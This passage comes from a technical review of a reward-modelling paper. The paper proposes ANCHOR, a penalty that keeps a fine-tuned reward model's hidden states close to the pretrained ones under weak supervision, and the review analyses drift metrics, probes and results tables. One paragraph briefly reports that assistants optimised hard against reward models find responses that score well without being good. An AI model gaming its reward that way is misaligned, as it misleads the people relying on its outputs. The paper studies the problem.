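| Replaces quality with irrelevant values (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 |
| Keeps topic and quality, adds irrelevant values (5, −5, −5, 5) | 0.66 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

In the first case the model has lost the only feature that separates good responses from bad, but the CKA distance is close to zero because topic accounts for most of the variation. In the second case the CKA distance is large, but the model has lost nothing, since the head can give the new feature a weight of zero.

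### Why a drift score is a poor guide to lost ability

Both kinds of error occur in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a small language model, starting with those along which the hidden states varied least. They counted a CKA distance as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The CKA distance passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier reading the hidden states had dropped from 80% to 63% on a sentiment task where random guessing would get 50%.

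A weighted version of CCA detected the damage much sooner, when about 55% of the directions were gone and accuracy had fallen to 75%. But it was also highly sensitive to differences that hardly matter. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different random starts than between one model's seventh layer and any other layer of that model.

CKA can also indicate a large change when the model's abilities are intact. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took the vectors from an image classifier's last hidden layer and moved those for some of the images further away, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the altered vectors with over 90% accuracy. They also trained a network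 to make the CKA between its own layers as high or as low as possible while keeping its outputs the same, and its accuracy went from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can also push CKA towards zero, even if the useful part of the hidden states is identical.

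Reward modelling could easily produce one of the changes that Davari and colleagues describe, although they caution that many applications may never produce them. Training pushes the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses apart, much as Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one group of images away from the rest. Some of the measured drift could therefore come from the model learning its task.

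The number of texts also affects these scores. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with CCA's invariances is the same for any two models when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and HelpSteer3's test set contains only 1,830 responses. CKA is affected less severely. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 as the dimensions increasingly outnumber the texts, even for unrelated random data. For two random matrices with 1,830 rows and 4,096 columns, it would be about 0.69. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias, and a corrected version of CKA is available. Le and colleagues do not report how many texts they used, which version of CCA they chose or whether they corrected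 CKA.

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over a range of possible tasks. Judging responses is only one task, so its readout can get much worse while the score hardly changes. The output also depends on the head. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks can have similar hidden states but different outputs, or different hidden states but the same outputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which compares the information two representations offer for reconstructing the input, and proves that similarity on this measure guarantees similarity on any task derived from the input. A large difference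 could still come from information that is irrelevant to the task.

Drift scores sometimes track performance on new data. Ding and colleagues took 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and measured how far each model's hidden states were from those of the model that did best on an unfamiliar test. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.46 for CKA and 0.57 for weighted CCA. They computed the distances only on familiar data, so the hidden states there contained some information about failure elsewhere. In a harder comparison, where the pretraining seed varied too, the correlations on two other tests were between 0.03 and 0.23.

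### How far the students drift

Le and colleagues measured drift in Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 by comparing each with the original 8-billion-parameter model. The drift was concentrated in the middle and final layers, which they expected because those layers are closer to the head. A change in an early layer also passes through all the later ones, so differences can build up in any fine-tuned model, whether or not it transfers well.

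They compared the naive student with a confidence-based one, whose loss has an extra term that favours confident predictions, and with several anchored ones. Their own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$, for moving the hidden states away from the pretrained ones. The anchored students generally drifted less than the naive and confidence-based students. This confirms that the penalty works as intended, but it doesn't show whether drift is harmful. The table lists each student's drift and its accuracy in percent, and includes the model trained on gold labels for reference.

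| Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 | Drift | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive student | High | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Confidence-based student | High | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
| Strongly anchored student ($\lambda = 10^{-2}$) | Low | 76.61 | 58.21 | 70.22 |
| Weakly anchored student ($\lambda = 10^{-4}$) | Moderate | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Trained on gold labels | Not reported | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

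Both anchored students do better than the naive one on all three datasets, as expected if drift is harmful. The strongly anchored student drifts least but does worse than the weakly anchored one. Le and colleagues conclude that controlled drift works best, with the model adapting to the task without moving too far. This is plausible, but it allows for both too much drift and too little, so it could fit almost any ranking of these students. It would be easier to test if it predicted the right amount of drift in advance.

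Drift is less able to explain the confidence-based student's results. This student generally drifts more than the weakly anchored student, but its accuracy is only 0.13 points lower on Anthropic Helpful and 0.29 points lower on UltraFeedback. It beats the naive student on those datasets by 6.60 and 2.84 points. A student can therefore get most of anchoring's gains on the two targets without staying as close to the pretrained model. The extra drift does come with lower accuracy on HelpSteer3, where the confidence-based student is 5.69 points behind the weakly anchored one.

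These measurements cover only one of the 12 combinations of model family and source dataset, and in that combination weak labels reduced the student's performance more than usual. Drift may matter less, or differently, for students whose performance drops little under weak supervision.

### The linear-probe test

Le and colleagues recognise that similar hidden states need not preserve the information that matters for judging responses, so they also tested for that information directly. They froze the hidden states of three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a new linear readout, called a probe, on each. The probes learned from HelpSteer3's gold labels and had no training on the two target datasets. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

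| Student whose hidden states the probe reads | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 71.07 | 55.06 | 69.33 |
| Confidence-based | 70.19 | 58.96 | 70.05 |
| ANCHOR | 75.19 | 59.95 | 70.25 |

The probe does best on ANCHOR's hidden states for all three datasets. Le and colleagues conclude that anchoring preserves more linearly accessible information about preferences. ANCHOR's lead over the naive student on Anthropic Helpful is 4.89 points, several times the standard error of about 1 point for 2,332 test pairs. On UltraFeedback the lead is 0.92 points, too small to mean much.

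The naive student's results are the best evidence that its hidden states are part of the problem. A new readout trained on gold labels improved accuracy by only 0.64 points on each target, whereas training the whole model on gold labels improved it by 6.56 and 4.81 points. If the weak labels had damaged only the student's head, the new readout should have helped much more.

However, the probe misses some of the available information. On HelpSteer3, it scores 71.07% using the naive student's hidden states, while the student's own head scores 75.74%. That head is also linear, and it was trained on worse labels. If both use the same vector, there must be a linear readout that scores at least 4.67 points higher than the probe. The probe may have overfitted, since it has thousands of weights and not many more training pairs, or it may use a different vector from the head. Either way, some of ANCHOR's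 advantage could come from its hidden states being easier to train a probe on, even if they contain no more information.

The confidence-based student also makes drift a less clear explanation of the failure. A probe on its hidden states recovers 3.90 of the 4.89 points that ANCHOR gains on Anthropic Helpful, even though those states have drifted further than ANCHOR's.

A probe can also do badly on Anthropic Helpful even if the student's hidden states still contain the relevant information. All three probes learned the preferences in HelpSteer3, so they would fail wherever Anthropic Helpful's annotators wanted something else. Training a probe on Anthropic Helpful's labels, using the same frozen hidden states, would show whether the student still represents what those annotators cared about.

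### Hidden states that have not moved

If moving away from the pretrained model were harmful in itself, a reward model with frozen hidden states should transfer best. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) froze a two-billion-weight Gemma model and trained only a small nonlinear head on preferences from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection. They compared it with an ordinary reward model fine-tuned with LoRA on the same data. They tested both on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and two unfamiliar datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

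| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |

With 400,000 pairs, the frozen model is 8.3 points behind on familiar data and 7.0 points behind on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are not good enough for judging responses and need fine-tuning. Here the model that drifted transferred better, so a large distance from the pretrained model is not by itself a sign of damage.

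With only 8,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model is still ahead on Unified-Feedback but falls 3.7 points behind the frozen one on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. The evidence is limited because the two models score almost the same on MT-Bench and Yang and colleagues report no error bars for any of these scores.

Le and colleagues train their HelpSteer3 students on 8,854 pairs, close to the size at which fine-tuning did harm. They also use a learning rate 20 times higher than Yang and colleagues used for LoRA, and three passes instead of two, so their students may drift further. Harmful drift is therefore more plausible for HelpSteer3 than the results with 400,000 pairs suggest. It is less plausible for Anthropic Helpful, where each student trains on 57,698 pairs. However, the two teams' setups differ in model, data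 and head, so the size at which fine-tuning starts to help may differ too.

### Is drift a cause?

Le and colleagues acknowledge that drift may not be the only cause of poor transfer, because the prompts, responses and labelling rules also change with the dataset. Their results do not show whether drift is even a major cause. Three measurements they do not report would help determine this.

One missing measurement is a probe on the untouched Llama model. Without it, there is no way to tell whether the naive student lost anything. If the probe scored much higher than 55.06% on Anthropic Helpful, naive fine-tuning would have removed useful information or made it harder to read. If it scored lower, even naive fine-tuning would have improved the features, and ANCHOR would have improved them more. It would then be wrong to say that ANCHOR works by preserving what pretraining provided. Given the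 results from Yang and colleagues, either outcome is possible at this amount of data.

It would also help to know how far models trained on gold labels drifted. If the naive student and the gold-trained model drifted equally far, the amount of drift could not explain the 6.56-point gap between them on Anthropic Helpful, though its direction still might. If the gold-trained model drifted much less, weak labels would be a likely source of the naive student's extra drift. The larger part of the shortfall remains even with gold labels, and drift can help explain that part only if gold-trained models drift too.

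Le and colleagues also do not report whether students that drift more transfer worse, which they could check across all 24 source–target pairs. A strong correlation would support their hypothesis, but it could also arise because a very unusual source dataset causes both more drift and worse transfer. Comparing students that share a source and a target but differ in random seed would avoid this problem. A weak correlation would be hard to interpret, since Ding and colleagues found that CKA and CCA often fail to track accuracy on new data even when that accuracy varies widely.

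ANCHOR provides the most direct evidence because it changes the amount of drift instead of only measuring it. Across all 24 pairs, it reduces the average shortfall against a model trained on the target from 6.37 points to 5.45. Even if ANCHOR works solely by limiting drift, the drift it prevents accounts for only about a seventh of the shortfall.

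## How does anchoring hidden states work, and how much does it help?

ANCHOR, short for Representation Anchoring, adds a penalty to the student's training loss that grows as its hidden states move away from those of the pretrained model. Le and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on new datasets by an average of 0.9 points over the naive student. The results ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 2.6, and anchoring made the student worse in about a quarter of the source–target pairs. It raised accuracy slightly more on the source datasets, by 1.1 points, so it may improve training in general rather than transfer in particular.

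### The algorithm

Training uses two copies of the same pretrained model. One is the student. The other is a reference, which stays frozen throughout. For each pair of responses, a training step works as follows:

1. The student scores both responses, and its scores give the usual cross-entropy loss against the weak teacher's soft label.
2. The reference model reads the same two texts and produces its own hidden states.
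3. At a chosen layer, the algorithm subtracts the reference's vector from the student's for every token of each response and squares the differences. It then averages them over the response's tokens and the vector's dimensions.
4. It adds the averages for the two responses, multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$, and adds the result to the loss.
5. It updates the student only.

Write $h_t$ for the student's vector at token $t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, with $n$ tokens in the response $y$ and $d$ numbers in each vector. The distance for one response and the full loss for a pair are

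$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,n}\sum_{t \in y}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\left[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\right]$$

The sum leaves out prompt tokens and padding. The prompt still affects the penalty, because each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the response's vectors. After training, only the student is needed, so the finished reward model is as fast as a naive one.

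The default version applies the penalty to the last layer, whose output feeds into the head. A middle-layer version averages the penalty over two layers, halfway and three quarters of the way through the model, which leaves the top layers freer to adapt.

Similar penalties already existed for image models. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, penalized the squared distance between pretrained and fine-tuned features. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that L1, L2 and distillation penalties, borrowed from research on learning tasks in sequence, also protect pretrained features better than plain fine-tuning. Le and colleagues' contribution is to apply this kind of penalty to reward models trained on weak labels.

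The value they use for $\lambda$, 0.0001, makes the penalty light. If fine-tuning moved every number in the hidden states by 1, the penalty would add 0.0002 to a preference loss that starts at about 0.69. The penalty can therefore restrain only movements that are very large or that hardly improve the fit to the labels.

Averaging the penalty over tokens also weakens the constraint on the last token's vector, the only one a standard reward head uses. That vector accounts for 1/389 of the penalty for a response of average length in HelpSteer3 and 1/38 in Anthropic Harmless. However, changing it usually changes the others too, since the same weights process every token. Penalising only the last token would test whether the averaging matters.

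### The two-dimensional example with an anchor

The earlier example based on the analysis by Kumar and colleagues shows what an anchor can do. There, all the training data were at $(1, 0)$ with label 1, and plain fine-tuning of a perfect pretrained feature, $(0.707, 0.707)$, predicted 0.625 on the second axis instead of 1. With an anchor, the loss becomes

$$(1 - v b_1)^2 + \lambda\,(b_1 - 0.707)^2$$

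Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when $b_1 = 0.707$ and $v = 1.414$. Neither term gives the second feature weight a gradient, so it stays at 0.707. The overall weights are therefore $(1, 1)$, the same as for a linear probe, and the prediction is correct on both axes. This is the minimum for any positive $\lambda$.

The size of $\lambda$ does affect how long the model takes to get there. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a head that starts at zero, the model first moves toward roughly the same solution as plain fine-tuning, and fits the label to within 1% in under two units of training time. The penalty then slowly pulls $b_1$ back, taking about 70 more units to undo half of its excess growth. A short run with a weak penalty could therefore end with much of the distortion remaining.

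The anchored model ends at the same solution as a linear probe, so it makes the same errors as the probe when the pretrained feature is imperfect. For example, if the feature gives too much weight to the second axis, the anchored model keeps that bias, while plain fine-tuning can by chance offset it.

The example also assumes that the frozen feature can fit the training labels exactly. If it can't, the two terms of the loss conflict, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda$ at zero the result is the naive student, and with a very large $\lambda$ on the last layer it is close to a linear head on frozen hidden states. The frozen features of real reward models probably can't fit the labels exactly, since frozen models did clearly worse than fine-tuned ones even on familiar data in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. So we should expect too strong an anchor to reduce accuracy.

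### Results across the 24 pairs

The table gives the anchored student's accuracy on each target dataset, in percent, and the change from the naive student in points.

| Source → target | Llama, anchored | Change | Qwen, anchored | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 61.15 | +6.73 | 56.82 | −2.57 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 71.82 | +3.13 | 72.11 | +4.52 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 66.34 | −2.51 | 70.60 | +3.39 |
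| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 71.12 | +0.63 | 74.31 | +0.58 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 70.49 | +0.22 | 69.73 | −1.09 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 66.55 | +3.81 | 65.22 | +1.76 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.37 | +0.65 | 88.46 | −1.56 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 89.00 | +0.51 | 84.38 | +1.13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 65.01 | +0.78 | 65.01 | +0.08 |
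| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 81.60 | +2.36 | 82.43 | −0.92 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 71.24 | +0.18 | 69.15 | −0.13 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.34 | −0.32 | 93.70 | +0.74 |

The largest gain is in the paper's opening example, Llama from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The median change is only 0.6 points.

Anchoring improves results more on the helpfulness datasets than on the harmlessness ones. The average change on helpfulness is 2.0 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 0.7 and −0.1 on harmlessness. The students had less to gain on harmlessness because their shortfall there was already much smaller.

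Seven of the 24 changes in the paper's accuracy table are losses. Its summary table of gains differs in a few cells and shows five losses and a tie. For example, the summary table lists a gain over the teacher of 2.37 points for the Llama student trained on RAIL and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the gain calculated from the accuracies is 1.72. Eight of the gains and five of the losses in the accuracy table are more than twice their standard error, based on the variation between seeds, so the losses are not all noise.

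Le and colleagues selected $\lambda$ by the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 validation data after training on HelpSteer3, and used the same value for every other model and dataset. No target labels influenced the choice. But this student's two targets account for 9.9 of the 22.1 points gained in total, and the other 22 pairs gained an average of 0.56 points. The value may suit this student best, or there may have been more damage to repair, because weak labels did more harm than usual when the source was HelpSteer3.

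The results on the source datasets are more consistent. The anchored student matches or beats the naive one on all 12, by up to 3.39 points (Qwen on HelpSteer3). On average it scores 0.11 points above the ceiling model trained on gold labels. If ANCHOR mainly protected features that the target datasets need and the source datasets don't, its gains should be larger on the targets. The gains are similar in size, which fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the penalty keeps the student from fitting its teacher's errors over three passes through the data.

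### Counting wins against other methods

Le and colleagues compare ANCHOR with the naive student, the confidence-based student, and SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons that help the weak model choose its labels. They report that ANCHOR is best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

The 60 comparisons consist of five for each of the 12 source settings: the source gain, two target gains and two net transfer scores (NTS). NTS equals the target gain unless the student falls below its teacher on the source, so a single good result on a target often counts twice. Recomputing everything from the accuracy table gives 36 wins or ties:

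| Measure | ANCHOR best or tied |
|---|---|
| Source gain | 10 of 12 |
| Target gain | 11 of 24 |
| Net transfer score | 15 of 24 |

ANCHOR has the highest target accuracy in slightly fewer than half of the pairs, which is still more than any other method. SEAM leads in seven, the naive student in four and the confidence-based student in two. ANCHOR does better on NTS because SEAM usually loses a lot of accuracy on the source. The headline count therefore supports ANCHOR as the best compromise between source and target, but not as the method most likely to have the highest accuracy on a given new dataset.

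### A transfer that anchoring makes worse

The anchored student beats its teacher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Qwen when transferred from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The naive student roughly matches its teacher's 59.43% accuracy there, but the anchored student gets about 61 fewer test pairs right than the teacher, which has less than a quarter as many weights.

A badly chosen penalty does not seem to be the cause. Accuracy falls further, to 54.31%, when $\lambda$ is a hundred times larger, and it is 55.43% with the middle-layer version. Le and colleagues conclude that preserving representations cannot remove every mismatch between source and target preferences.

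Other results for the same pair suggest that the labels are the cause. The larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels also scores below the teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Yet a student trained on SEAM's labels for HelpSteer3 scores 67.63% on Anthropic Helpful and only 64.15% on HelpSteer3 itself. The large model can evidently learn to judge Anthropic Helpful's responses quite well without training on that dataset, but not by learning HelpSteer3's own preferences more accurately. The anchored student scored 3.39 points higher than the naive one on HelpSteer3 but 2.57 points lower on Anthropic Helpful, as one would expect if the two datasets' labelling rules conflict.

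### The strength of the penalty and the choice of layer

Le and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) and both choices of layer for three of their students. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for the naive student, which is trained without an anchor.

| Student | Test dataset | No anchor | Last layer, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | Last layer, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Middle layers, $\lambda = 0.0001$ |
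|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 77.60 | 76.61 | 76.17 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 54.42 | 61.15 | 58.21 | 57.38 |
| | UltraFeedback | 68.69 | 71.82 | 70.22 | 72.11 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 76.56 | 77.84 | 77.37 | 77.64 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 63.46 | 65.22 | 60.55 | 65.05 |
| | HelpSteer3 | 70.82 | 70.49 | 69.73 | 69.01 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 72.68 | 76.07 | 73.33 | 75.05 |
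| | Anthropic Helpful | 59.39 | 56.82 | 54.31 | 55.43 |
| | UltraFeedback | 67.59 | 72.11 | 71.31 | 71.73 |

(For Qwen from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3, the full accuracy table has 69.73 where this one has 70.49. Since 69.73 is also the result for the strongest penalty, this may be a copying error.)

The smallest value of $\lambda$ was best or tied for best among the three in all nine rows, as expected if real pretrained features are useful but imperfect. A stronger anchor would do no harm if the features were perfect, as in the two-dimensional example, but the strongest anchor lowers the UltraFeedback-trained Qwen student's score on Anthropic Helpful from 63.46% to 60.55%, below both the naive student and the teacher.

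The best $\lambda$ is the smallest one tested, so an even smaller value might do better, especially in the two rows where every anchored version does worse than the naive student. If so, the reported gains understate what anchoring can achieve.

Anchoring the last layer beats anchoring the middle ones in eight of the nine rows, but only one difference is larger than 1.5 points, the 3.77 points for Llama from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. This evidence for the last layer is modest, and it conflicts with Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that preserving the last layer alone did little to prevent forgetting in image models. They penalised changes in several layers at once. Le and colleagues tested the last layer and the middle layers separately, so a combined penalty is an obvious next experiment.

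### Picking the best of four responses

A gain in pairwise accuracy matters only if it makes the reward model better at the tasks it is used for, such as reranking. Le and colleagues tested reranking on UltraFeedback by having the Llama reward models pick the best of four responses to each prompt. Random choice would be right 25% of the time.

| Source dataset | Naive | Confidence-based | ANCHOR |
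|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.17% | 47.09% | 48.86% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.18% | 44.21% | 45.24% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.55% | 52.84% | 55.47% |

ANCHOR picks the best response most often in all three cases. Its average lead over the naive student is 2.22 points, or about one more correct choice per 45 prompts. The test uses one model family and one target dataset, on which the anchored Llama students had already beaten the naive ones in pairwise accuracy. It confirms that students that rank pairs better also choose better among four responses, but it does not measure whether people would prefer the chosen responses.

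Choosing among four candidates is also a mild test of a reward model. When an assistant is optimised harder against a reward model, it can find responses that score well without being good. Yang and colleagues tested selection from up to 405 responses, using a stronger reward model to judge true quality. With some ordinary reward models, true quality levelled off or fell beyond roughly 150 candidates while the scores kept rising. The problem appeared sooner with full reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues leave such tests of ANCHOR to future work.

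ANCHOR adds little to training time or memory use. In a representative run, it took 4.11 minutes against 3.62 for the naive method, about 14% more. Those times must be for a short stretch of training, since the whole set of experiments took about 2,400 GPU-hours. Peak memory was practically unchanged at about 38.7 gigabytes per GPU, although a second copy of an eight-billion-weight model would normally need some 16 gigabytes. This is probably because LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so the student can serve as the reference when its LoRA additions are switched off, and no second copy has to be stored.

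### Would anchoring help a model trained on gold labels?

The penalty uses neither the teacher nor its labels. In the two-dimensional example, the anchor corrects a distortion that arises even when the label is correct. Gold labels may need an anchor more than soft labels do, because they can distort the features further.

The image experiments support this. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on one image task at a time using correct labels. They then trained linear probes on other tasks to measure how much information the features had lost. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs with the probe-first method that Kumar and colleagues recommend, average probe accuracy on eight other tasks was 3.75 points lower than with the pretrained model. With the feature penalty added, it was 1.32 points higher than with the pretrained model, and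 accuracy on the satellite photographs dropped only from 98.87% to 98.22%. The penalty used only satellite photographs, yet it also kept the features close to the pretrained ones on traffic signs and everyday objects. This is encouraging for ANCHOR, which likewise uses only source responses. But each probe was trained on the new task's own labels, so these tests did not involve a conflict between labelling rules.

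The closest evidence on reward models comes from Yang and colleagues, who regularised hidden states in a different way. Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the language model's original output for predicting text alongside the new reward head. While the reward head learns from preferences, the text output learns to give the preferred response a high probability. Both read the same hidden states, so those states have to remain useful for generating text. The preference labels came with the dataset, not from a weak teacher. Accuracies for the two-billion-weight Gemma model, in percent, were:

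| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (source) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

With 400,000 pairs, GRM gains 1.1 points on the source and 6.4 and 2.2 points on the unfamiliar datasets. A method that preserves transferable features should produce larger gains on unfamiliar data, and GRM shows this more clearly than ANCHOR does. GRM worked best at a moderate strength and transferred worse when the extra loss was absent or too strong. It also helped when Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, so it helps with or without this added noise. However, GRM does not penalise distance from the pretrained model, so its success does not guarantee that ANCHOR would work equally well with gold labels.

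Le and colleagues calculate that weak labels add only 0.23 points to the anchored student's shortfall on new datasets, compared with 1.15 for the naive student. Both numbers compare the student with a gold-trained model that had no anchor, and they report no gold-trained model with one. The drop from 1.15 to 0.23 could mean that anchoring removes most of the harm from weak labels. It could also mean that anchoring improves any reward model by about 0.9 points, in which case an anchored gold-trained model would still be 1.15 points ahead of the anchored student.

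The individual results give some reason to suspect that anchoring is a general improvement. In 11 of the 24 pairs, the anchored student beats the unanchored ceiling model on the target, even though the ceiling model was trained on gold labels and the student on worse ones. For Qwen from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3, the anchored student is ahead by 5.24 points, though the naive student was already ahead by 1.85. Retraining the ceiling models with the same penalty would separate the two explanations and require no new data or labels.

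## Do other ways of staying close to the pretrained model work as well?

None of the simpler restraints that Le and colleagues tried matches ANCHOR overall, but they compared them on very few students. A penalty on changes to the weights comes closest, though they tested it on only one student. Stopping early, lowering the LoRA rank and scaling the finished update to 75% all improved transfer for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 but worsened it for the Qwen student trained on the same data. Yang and colleagues instead preserve the model's ability to generate text. This gave large gains on unfamiliar data, though their labels did not come from a weak teacher.

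### What each method limits

Each method restricts a different part of fine-tuning. The last column gives the number of source settings, out of 12, in which Le and colleagues tried the method with weak labels.

| Method | What it limits | Settings with weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | Movement of the hidden states on the training responses | 12 |
| L2-SP | Movement of the weights | 1 |
| Weight interpolation | Size of the finished update | 3 |
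| Early stopping | Number of training steps | 2 |
| Lower LoRA rank | Number of directions in which each weight matrix can change | 2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | Distance between the starting head and a good one | None |
| Text-generation loss | Loss of the ability to produce text | None |

The next table gives each HelpSteer3 student's gain over its weak teacher, in points, on HelpSteer3 itself (H3), Anthropic Helpful (AH) and UltraFeedback (UF).

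| Training method | Llama, H3 | Llama, AH | Llama, UF | Qwen, H3 | Qwen, AH | Qwen, UF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 | −3.84 | −3.17 | −0.58 |
| LoRA rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 | −3.73 | −3.72 | −3.29 |
| Update scaled to 75% | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 | −6.23 | −4.00 | −0.12 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
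| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 0.33 | −2.61 | 4.69 |

### Penalising changes to the weights

L2-SP (the letters SP stand for "starting point") adds the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights to the loss. If $\Delta W$ is the total change to a weight matrix, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2$$

summed over all the matrices that training can change. ANCHOR has the same form but measures the change in hidden states instead.

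If a layer's weights change by $\Delta W$, its output for an input vector $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, whose length is at most $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\lVert x\rVert$. L2-SP keeps $\Delta W$ small, so it limits the change for every possible text, including texts from datasets the student never sees, whereas ANCHOR limits the change only on the source responses. However, L2-SP penalizes any two weight changes of equal size equally, even if one alters the hidden states of every response and the other affects none. In the two-dimensional example of feature distortion, the two penalties are identical if L2-SP covers only the feature weights, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

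For the Llama student, L2-SP has a target gain of 9.03 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 7.93 for ANCHOR. On Anthropic Helpful, L2-SP gains only 4.16 points, compared with 8.19 for ANCHOR. This means L2-SP gets about 19 more test pairs right than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback and about 94 fewer on Anthropic Helpful.

These numbers come from the middle one of three penalty strengths. The full set of target gains looks less clear-cut:

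| Penalty strength | L2-SP, AH | L2-SP, UF | L2-SP, average | ANCHOR, AH | ANCHOR, UF | ANCHOR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 5.63 | 7.33 | 6.48 | 5.25 | 6.33 | 5.79 |
| Middle | 4.16 | 9.03 | 6.60 | 7.10 | 6.69 | 6.90 |
| Weakest | 6.16 | 7.58 | 6.87 | 8.19 | 7.93 | 8.06 |

The middle L2-SP setting has the highest source gain of the three, so it is a fair choice under the rule used for ANCHOR, which also relied only on source data. But it is L2-SP's worst setting on Anthropic Helpful and its best on UltraFeedback. The gains do not rise or fall steadily with the strength of the penalty, which suggests some of the differences are noise. Le and colleagues give no standard deviations for these runs.

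Averaged over the two targets, L2-SP gains between 6.5 and 6.9 points at all three strengths. ANCHOR gains less than that at its strongest setting and about the same at its middle one. At its weakest setting, it gains 1.2 points more than the best L2-SP result. The evidence that restraining hidden states works better than restraining weights therefore comes from one ANCHOR setting on one student. Both L2-SP and ANCHOR are clearly better than the naive student, which averages 3.1. The confidence-based student has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, but it averages 7.9, more than any version of L2-SP.

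### Training for less time or with fewer weights

Early stopping keeps the version of the student that does best on held-out source data. Le and colleagues do not say whether that data had gold labels or the teacher's labels. If the labels were gold, early stopping used information that a real weak-to-strong student would lack.

Early stopping raises the Llama student's average target gain from 3.1 points to 5.0, roughly two fifths of the improvement that ANCHOR makes. It lowers the Qwen student's average target gain from 0.1 to −1.9. The Qwen student's source gain also falls, from −3.06 to −3.84, even though the stopping point was chosen using source data. That drop is small enough to be noise, but it gives no sign that the Qwen student had trained for too long.

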